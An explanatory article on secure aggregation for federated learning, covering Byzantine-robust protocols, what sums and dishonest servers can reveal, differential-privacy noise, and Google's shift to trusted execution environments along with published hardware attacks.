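Checking an update against a fixed rule does not show whether it is unusual compared with the others. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA, a protocol that compares updates using their shares. Each client secret-shares its whole update using Shamir's scheme and publishes Feldman commitments. For every pair of updates, each client then computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends this one number to the server.

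Suppose one client shares the number 5 as 8, 11 and 14, and another shares 4 as 6, 8 and 10. The differences between their shares are 2, 3 and 4, with squares 4, 9 and 16. Interpolating the squares gives 3·4 − 3·9 + 16 = 1, the squared distance between 5 and 4. For vectors, the clients add up the squares over all entries. The results lie on a polynomial of degree 2T, and the server corrects false answers with Reed–Solomon decoding.

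The server selects updates with a rule called multi-Krum. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its N − A − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. With N = 6 updates (2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 20) and A = 1 dishonest client, each score covers three neighbours. Both updates of 3 score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while the update of 20 scores 225 + 256 + 289 = 770. The server repeats this until it has selected m updates. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates, and the server decodes only the sum.

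BREA works if

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, S + 2T).

The term S + 2T comes from decoding the distances, and m + 2 comes from the selection rule. In the main experiment, N = 40, A = 12, T = 7 and m = 13, so the right-hand side equals N if at most one client is missing. The server leaves out at least 15 of the 28 honest updates in each round.

With 12 of the 40 clients dishonest, BREA trained a model to recognise handwritten digits about as well as ordinary federated averaging did with no dishonest clients. Federated averaging failed to converge under the same attack. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits split among 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest, who each held only one or two kinds of digit. But the dishonest clients sent uniformly random vectors, whose entries would typically be around a million after decoding, which makes them about as easy to recognise as harmful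 updates can be. So and colleagues acknowledge that distances between updates cannot always separate an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, and their convergence proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

BREA reveals more to the server than ordinary secure aggregation does, because the server learns the distance between every pair of updates (780 distances for 40 clients). These distances determine the shape that the updates form, though not its position or orientation. A distance of zero shows that two clients sent the same update. If the server controls a few clients and knows their updates, the distances also help it locate the others. The analysis by So and colleagues excludes such collusion between the server and clients.

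*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a further leak. As with other products of shares, the polynomial the server decodes is not random. In the example it is 1 + 2x + x², the square of 1 + x, so it also reveals how the clients' random coefficients differ. ByzSecAgg adds fresh randomness to prevent this, but the server still sees the distances.

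The commitments are even weaker with the prime used in the experiments, p = 2³² − 5. An attacker using standard methods can find an exponent in a group of that size with about 130,000 multiplications, so Feldman commitments would not hide the values they commit to. A real system would need a much larger p, which would make every share longer.

### Trust scores instead of distances

Xia and colleagues' own protocol, ByITFL, does not show the server any distances. It builds on FLTrust, a method in which the server computes a reference update from its own small dataset. FLTrust gives each client a trust score based on how closely its update's direction matches the reference's, and updates that point the other way get a score of zero. The server then averages the updates, weighted by their scores.

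In ByITFL, the clients compute this average on shares. They first scale their updates to length 1 and share them with Lagrange coded computing, using polynomials in two variables to check the shares. The server verifies each length without learning more about the update. ByITFL replaces ReLU, which gives opposing updates a score of zero, with a polynomial. The original version needed a polynomial of degree about 6. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* reduces the degree to 3, with a polynomial that gives a score of 1.23 to an update in exactly the reference direction, 0.01 to one at a right angle and −0.08 to one in the opposite direction. An attacker gains nothing from the small negative score, because reversing its update would give it more influence.

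The server could learn something about the clients even from the sum of the scores, so the clients multiply both this sum and the weighted sum of the updates by the same secret random number. Working modulo 17, if the two sums are 3 and 6 and the random number is 5, the server receives 15 and 13 (30 modulo 17) and learns only that their quotient is 2. In practice, the server also has to recover fractions from such quotients modulo p.

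With a score polynomial of degree 3, ByITFL requires

N ≥ 5(K + T − 1) + 2A + S + 1.

With 40 clients, of whom ten are dishonest and four are missing, it can keep updates secret from three colluding clients. Its secrecy is unconditional, but each client's communication per entry grows with N³, where N is the number of clients, compared with N for BREA. For 40 clients, that is 1,600 times as much communication, ignoring constant factors.

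A second version, LoByITFL, brings the growth back down to N and needs only N ≥ K + T + A + S clients. In the same setting, it can resist 25 colluders. It relies on a trusted party to do much of the work before training by handing out multiplication triples and authentication codes. If updates are not split into blocks, each client receives about 200 vectors for every planned training step, each the same length as its update.

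The table shows test accuracy when ten of the 40 clients are dishonest. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 65.9% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust, Fashion-MNIST | ByITFL, Fashion-MNIST | FLTrust, CIFAR-10 | ByITFL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.6% | 88.5% | 60.4% | 53.1% |
| Min-Max | 86.5% | 88.7% | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| A little is enough | 66.4% | 32.7% | 20.9% | 27.1% |

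Label flipping means training on wrong labels, and the other two attacks harm the model with updates that stay close to the honest ones. ByITFL does about as well as FLTrust overall, so secrecy reduces robustness only slightly, but neither stops the last attack. Results can also depend on small details. A different attack reduced ByITFL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17.8%, and leaving out the final rescaling of the average raised it to 62.7%.

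These methods have the strongest guarantees when all clients have similar data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) addresses clients whose data differ. It considers mixing each gradient with its nearest neighbours before taking the robust average, and requires that neither the server nor colluding clients learn which gradients are neighbours.

### Three rounds despite disruptive clients

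Armadillo, a system by Ma and colleagues, again uses proofs about individual updates and makes them efficient enough for one server and many clients. As in OPA, each client encrypts its update with a short key and secret-shares only the key among a committee. The client also proves to the server that it encrypted the update correctly, that its key shares are consistent and that the update is not too large.

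Shares at the points 1, 2 and 3 are consistent if they lie on a line, which means that y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = 0. The correct shares 8, 11 and 14 satisfy this equation, while 8, 11 and 15 give 1. With more shares there are more such equations, and the test checks a random combination of them. Bad shares pass with probability 1/p. The client proves that the combination is zero for the shares it has committed to, so the server never sees them.

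A client can still send a committee member something other than the share it committed to. Suppose one of three clients sends a good share to member 1 and a bad one to member 2. If each member simply leaves out bad shares, member 1 adds up shares from three clients and member 2 from only two, so their sums are no longer shares of the same total. Armadillo therefore lets member 2 complain to the server and reveal the bad share. The server re-encrypts that share with member 2's public key. If the result matches the message that the client sent, the complaint is genuine, and the server tells all members to leave that client out. The server then uses Reed–Solomon decoding to correct any false sums from dishonest members.

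The client proves that its update is no longer than a bound B by showing that B² minus the update's squared length is a sum of four squares. Lagrange proved that every non-negative whole number is such a sum, and a negative number never is. For the update (3, 4) and B = 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. For (5, 5), it is 36 − 50 = −14, which is not a sum of squares. But −14 could be a sum of squares modulo p, so the client also gives a rougher proof that all the numbers are too small to wrap around.

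Armadillo takes three rounds, and only the committee has to stay for the last two. The closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, finds cheating clients step by step and typically needs 9 to 13 rounds for 500 to 2,000 clients. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, the server spent 12 seconds waiting for messages with Armadillo and 90 to 130 seconds with ACORN-robust. With computation included, Armadillo was 5 to 7 times faster, though Ma and colleagues had to estimate ACORN-robust's performance because nobody had implemented it.

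Armadillo requires that fewer than a third of the clients, and fewer than a third of the committee, be missing or dishonest. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol. The proofs still take most of the time. A client needed about 18 seconds for an update of 16,384 entries, including 14 seconds to prove that each entry was within a size limit. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of entries, that proof alone would take about 15 minutes for a million entries.

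### Small updates can still do harm

A bound on the length of each update limits how far one client can move the average. If 1,000 clients send updates no longer than B, a single client can contribute at most B/1,000 to the average, and 100 acting together at most B/10. However, they can do so in every round, and the bound does not restrict the direction of their updates. Ma and colleagues describe it as a first line of defence. They cite an analysis in which a bound at the 90th percentile of the lengths of honest clients' updates stopped almost all attacks that rely on enlarged updates, but note that more sophisticated attacks evade such bounds.

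In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs and to behave normally otherwise. ByITFL scales every update to the same length and also checks its direction, which is stricter than a bound on length. With ten dishonest clients out of 40, the backdoor still worked on 99.9% of the targeted images in Fashion-MNIST and 95.2% in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.0% and 68.4%, slightly higher than without an attack.

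## What the sum and the server can still reveal

Secure aggregation is designed to let the server learn only the sum, but the sum can reveal a lot. If only two clients take part, each can work out the other's update. Larger groups hide each update better, though Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered most of the sentences that four clients had contributed to an average. A dishonest server can also influence who contributes to the sum and what they send.

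### How much a single sum reveals

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measured how many bits of information the sum reveals about one client's update. The leak shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clients, both in theory and in experiments with 2 to 50 clients. With more than 20 clients and a batch of 32 images per client, one round revealed less than 2% of the information in a batch of handwritten digits and less than 5% for the colour photos of CIFAR-10.

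A leak of 5% of a batch is about 2,245 bits, more than the 1,403 bits the paper estimates for one CIFAR-10 photo, so the measurement doesn't rule out a complete leak of a single image. The leak also grows in proportion to the number of training rounds. Only honest clients that stay connected help hide each client's update, so a round of 100 clients with 30 missing and 50 colluding protects no better than a round of 20 honest clients.

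An attacker may need only one bit of information, such as whether a hospital's training data included a certain patient. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack in which the server has narrowed a client's update to two candidates and uses the sum to choose between them. The other clients' updates act as noise that makes this choice harder.

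Suppose 20 other clients' updates have entries drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, and the two candidate updates differ by 1 in every entry. If each update has one entry, the other clients' total typically varies by about 1.3, and the server guesses wrong about 35% of the time. If each update has 40 independent entries, the server can combine the evidence from all of them, and the formula that Ngo and colleagues use gives an error rate below 1%.

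Entries of real updates are correlated, so the clues partly overlap. The server still rarely mistook either candidate for the other in tests on census records and handwritten digits. The test favours the attacker, who knows both candidates and the typical distribution of the other updates, but differential privacy must hold against such an attacker too. Ngo and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation needs added noise.

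### Comparing sums from different rounds

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 send the updates 4, 7 and 9 in one round, which add up to 20. If client 3 misses the next round and the other two send the same updates, the sum is 11. The server can then subtract 11 from 20 to get client 3's update, 9, even though each round was secure on its own.

The server can recover individual updates even without a round in which only one client is missing. If three rounds cover clients 1 and 2, clients 2 and 3, and clients 1 and 3, the sums are 11, 16 and 13. Client 1's update is then (11 + 13 − 16)/2 = 4, and the server can find the other two the same way. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) points out that every round gives the server another equation of this kind. It proves that if each round includes a fixed fraction of the N clients, chosen at random, the server can almost certainly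 recover every update after N rounds.

The proof assumes that updates stay the same from round to round. They normally change with the model, but they change less as training converges, and a dishonest server can send out the same model again. Having many participants offers some protection. Google trained one keyboard model with 8.5 million phones in 3,000 rounds, which gives far too few equations to solve for every phone's update. But 20 hospitals could complete 20 rounds in a day, which might give enough equations to solve for every hospital's update.

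To address this, So and colleagues put clients into fixed batches and always select whole batches. If clients 1 and 2 always appear together, no combination of sums can separate them. However, a batch can't participate if any of its members is unavailable, so fewer clients take part in each round and training takes longer.

A server may not need complete updates to learn about the training data. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that follows the protocol, separates only a few features of each client's update, and uses them to detect whether a record was in the training data. This worked better than first trying to separate the whole updates.

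### Groups full of fake clients

A server that controls all the other participants can find a client's update by subtracting their updates from the sum. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that secure aggregation relies on the other clients being real, and that users cannot check this.

The server usually picks the participants, so it can fill a round with clients that collude with it even if they are a small part of the population. If 1% of 100,000 clients collude, the server has 1,000 to choose from, enough for a round of several hundred. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) takes this choice away from the server. Each client enters its secret key and some public data into a verifiable random function, which returns a random-looking number and a proof that the client computed it correctly. The number determines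 whether the client takes part, and the other participants check the proof. With 1% of clients colluding, a round of 300 would then contain about three of them on average.

Lotto lengthened training rounds by less than 10%. It keeps the share of colluders among participants close to their share of the population, but it cannot lower their share of the population, so an operator who registers enough devices can still place a real client in a group where every other participant is colluding. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests that phones with secure hardware could prove to each other that they run the correct program, which would protect honest clients even if the server knew or controlled the other updates.

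### Different models for different clients

Clients compute their updates from parameters that the server sends them, so a dishonest server has some control over what goes into the sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can send its target the real model and send everyone else altered models that make their updates zero. The sum is then the target's update. This works with any number of clients, even if the aggregation protocol is perfectly secure.

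Clients could refuse to upload an all-zero update. But in a subtler version of the attack, the server suppresses only a handful of parameters, and honest clients cannot reliably notice this change. Pasquini and colleagues used this version to test whether a target's batch contained a particular image, and were right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images.

A better defence is to check that all clients have the same model. Clients can sign a short fingerprint of the model they received and compare it with the others', but this may take another round of messages. Pasquini and colleagues also propose making the masks depend on the model. Two clients with the same model then compute the same mask, say 5, which cancels as usual. If client 2 has a different model, it computes a different mask, say 13. With updates 4 and 7, the clients upload 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 − 13 = −6. These add up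 to 3 instead of 11, and the server cannot remove the leftover masks. *Flamingo* (2023) describes the same defence and notes that it adds no overhead to its protocol.

This doesn't help if the server sends the same harmful model to everyone. It also rules out some legitimate forms of training, such as asynchronous training, in which clients work on different versions of the model.

### Hiding entries that few clients contribute

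Some attacks work because only one client contributes to an entry of the sum. In the keyboard example, suppose three clients send the following values for four words.

| | clinic | lunch | meet | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The sum's entry for "clinic" is client 3's value, 6. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) reveal an entry only if a minimum number of clients contributed a non-zero value to it. If the minimum is two, the server learns the sums for "lunch" and "meet" but not the one for "clinic".

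To achieve this, each client adds an extra mask only to its non-zero entries. The method builds on *Flamingo*, whose decryptors can compute these masks. The server sends the decryptors a list of which clients contributed to each entry, and they return the total mask for each entry that has at least the minimum number of contributors.

The server learns nothing by lying about who contributed. Suppose client 3 hides its 6 with the mask 9 and sends 15. If the server falsely reports that client 1 also contributed to "clinic", the decryptors return 9 plus client 1's mask for that entry, say 7. Client 1 never added this mask, so the server computes 15 − (9 + 7) = −1 instead of 6. Colluding clients could also falsely claim to have contributed, so the decryptors raise the minimum number of contributors by the largest number of clients that might collude.

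The method added 7.6 seconds of computation per round with 256 clients, updates of 5 million entries and the extra masks on a tenth of those entries. Suimon and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with 100 clients, requiring at least 20 or 30 contributors per entry. This requirement reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point when all clients had similar data. The reduction was up to five points when each client had only two kinds of digit, because fewer entries reached the minimum.

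The method has a serious drawback for text, because the server and the decryptors learn which entries of each client's update are nonzero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor threat for the reconstruction attacks they address, but acknowledge that it can reveal properties of a client's data. In the keyboard example, the server would learn which words each client typed, information that ordinary secure aggregation hides.

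### What differential privacy adds

Secret sharing and masks hide the data while the parties compute, but they do not limit what the correct result reveals, which differential privacy does. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a review of 22 works that combine the two approaches, calls these goals input confidentiality and output privacy. A trained model needs output privacy even if nobody saw an individual update, because people who use the model may be able to extract examples it has memorised.

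A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set R of possible results,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in R) + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. With ε = 6, the factor is about 403. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, including everyone else's data.

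In training, each client first caps the length of its update, which limits how much one person can change the sum. Random noise scaled to that limit then hides the change. An attacker can combine the results of many rounds, so every round uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε the designer will accept.

The definition may also protect less than it seems to. Only 27% of the works that Capano and colleagues reviewed protect all of a user's data. The rest protect only single records, even though a phone user may contribute thousands of phrases.

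### Who adds the noise

Suppose 10,000 clients take part and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. A trusted server could add this noise, but a dishonest one could skip it. If each client instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, enough to protect its own update without any help, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10 · √10,000 = 1,000, which makes the sum much less accurate. Capano and colleagues mention a Google telemetry system of this type that failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

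With secure aggregation, each of the 10,000 clients can add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the noise in the sum is 0.1 · √10,000 = 10, the same as with a trusted server. This noise alone would barely protect an individual update, but the masks hide those updates. Since masking uses whole numbers, the noise must be whole numbers too, drawn for example from a rounded version of the bell curve.

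Colluding clients can leave out their part of the noise or tell the server what it was. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 clients, 70 of whom took part in each of 50 rounds. If 40% of the participants added no noise, a planned ε of 6 became 11.8, which raises the factor in the definition from 403 to about 133,000. Clients can prepare for this by adding more noise than they would need if everyone were honest. In the example with 10,000 clients, allowing for 40% colluders raises the standard deviation from 10 to 12.9 if everyone is in fact honest.

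This precaution fails if the server fills a round with fake clients, because only the target's own noise of 0.1 remains. Sending clients different models is less damaging because the other honest clients still add their noise, but the server knows that anything it can make out belongs to the target.

Several servers can also generate the noise together on secret shares, so that none of them knows the noise and can subtract it. This takes more computation and communication. Alternatively, a partly trusted server can draw the noise but never see the result. In most of the works that Capano and colleagues reviewed, each party adds its own part of the noise, which takes the least computation and communication.

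Servers can also carry out the whole training on secret-shared data, so nobody sees a sum after each round. In experiments by Capano and colleagues, this could be 1,000 times slower than training on unprotected data. Federated learning was about ten times faster than training on secret-shared data, but it reveals the noisy sum of each round.

### Google's move to trusted hardware

Google has used two generations of secure aggregation on a large scale. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that their use remained limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages. In May 2026, Google announced a protocol in which each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help the server decrypt only the noisy total. Its first use is to measure how well Android SafetyCore's safety features, such as protection from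 unwanted content, work.

The server runs this protocol inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware proves that the server follows the protocol, and the encryption protects individual contributions even from someone who breaks into the hardware.

Google replaced secure aggregation with TEEs for training its Gboard keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing gradients. Each upload includes a policy listing the programs allowed to process the data. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The programs and policies appear in a public log, so outsiders can check that the training adds the promised noise.

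The table compares the old and new systems. Its privacy budgets are in zCDP, a measure related to ε. As with ε, smaller values mean more privacy.

| | Gradients from phones | Encrypted data in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Phones used, Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Most contributions per phone, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Noise multiplier for a budget of 0.232, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
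| Privacy budget, live test in English | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time, live test in English | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Much of the gain comes from collecting the data first. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on wi-fi, so some phones contributed often and many never did. The new one can spread contributions evenly, and hiding a phone's contributions takes less noise when it contributes less often.

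In the live test, typing speed and the proportion of words users corrected stayed about the same, so Google used the improvement here to strengthen privacy instead of accuracy. The budget fell to a third, but ε fell by less. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion gives an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters.

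### Trusting hardware or trusting other parties

A TEE can run any program, including the non-linear functions that are so slow to compute on secret shares. It also prevents several of the attacks on sums, because the server cannot swap the model or skip the noise without changing the program, and fake clients cannot weaken noise that the program itself adds.

But the program works on decrypted data, so everything depends on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing. Gboard's system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and researchers published attacks on both in 2026:

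- *Mior* (2026) needs only control of the host's software. On SEV-SNP, it can read and change protected memory and forge the reports that prove which program is running.
- *SKYFALL* extracts data that protected virtual machines on AMD processors leave behind in the processor's cache.
- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board that makes writes to memory disappear. It affects both technologies and can forge reports on TDX, but the attacker needs physical access to the server.

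Physical access and control of the host software are hard for an outsider to get, but the company that runs the data centre has both, and users are not supposed to have to trust that company. None of these attacks was demonstrated against Gboard's servers. A successful attack there would expose the training data itself, whereas breaking a secure aggregation protocol exposes updates.

The proof that a TEE runs the right program can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

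Secret sharing avoids these hardware risks, but it fails if too many parties collude, and users can rarely check this either. Google's SafetyCore design combines both protections, but so far only for sums, while the Gboard system can run arbitrary training programs.

### Secure aggregation outside Google

Meta's Papaya system also relies on TEEs, according to Daly and colleagues, but phones still compute the gradients and the TEEs only add them up. Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph, as Capano and colleagues report. It uses the results to create Memories, which are personalised collections of a user's photos.

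Pharmaceutical companies have used secure aggregation to train a joint model for drug discovery without showing each other their data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) acknowledges that a dishonest company could still find out that one of the others had trained on a particular compound. If every company took part in every round, the dishonest company could not tell which one, because it would have no sums over different groups to compare. The companies relied on legal agreements to cover the remaining risk. Secure aggregation also made it harder to measure each company's contribution to the model.
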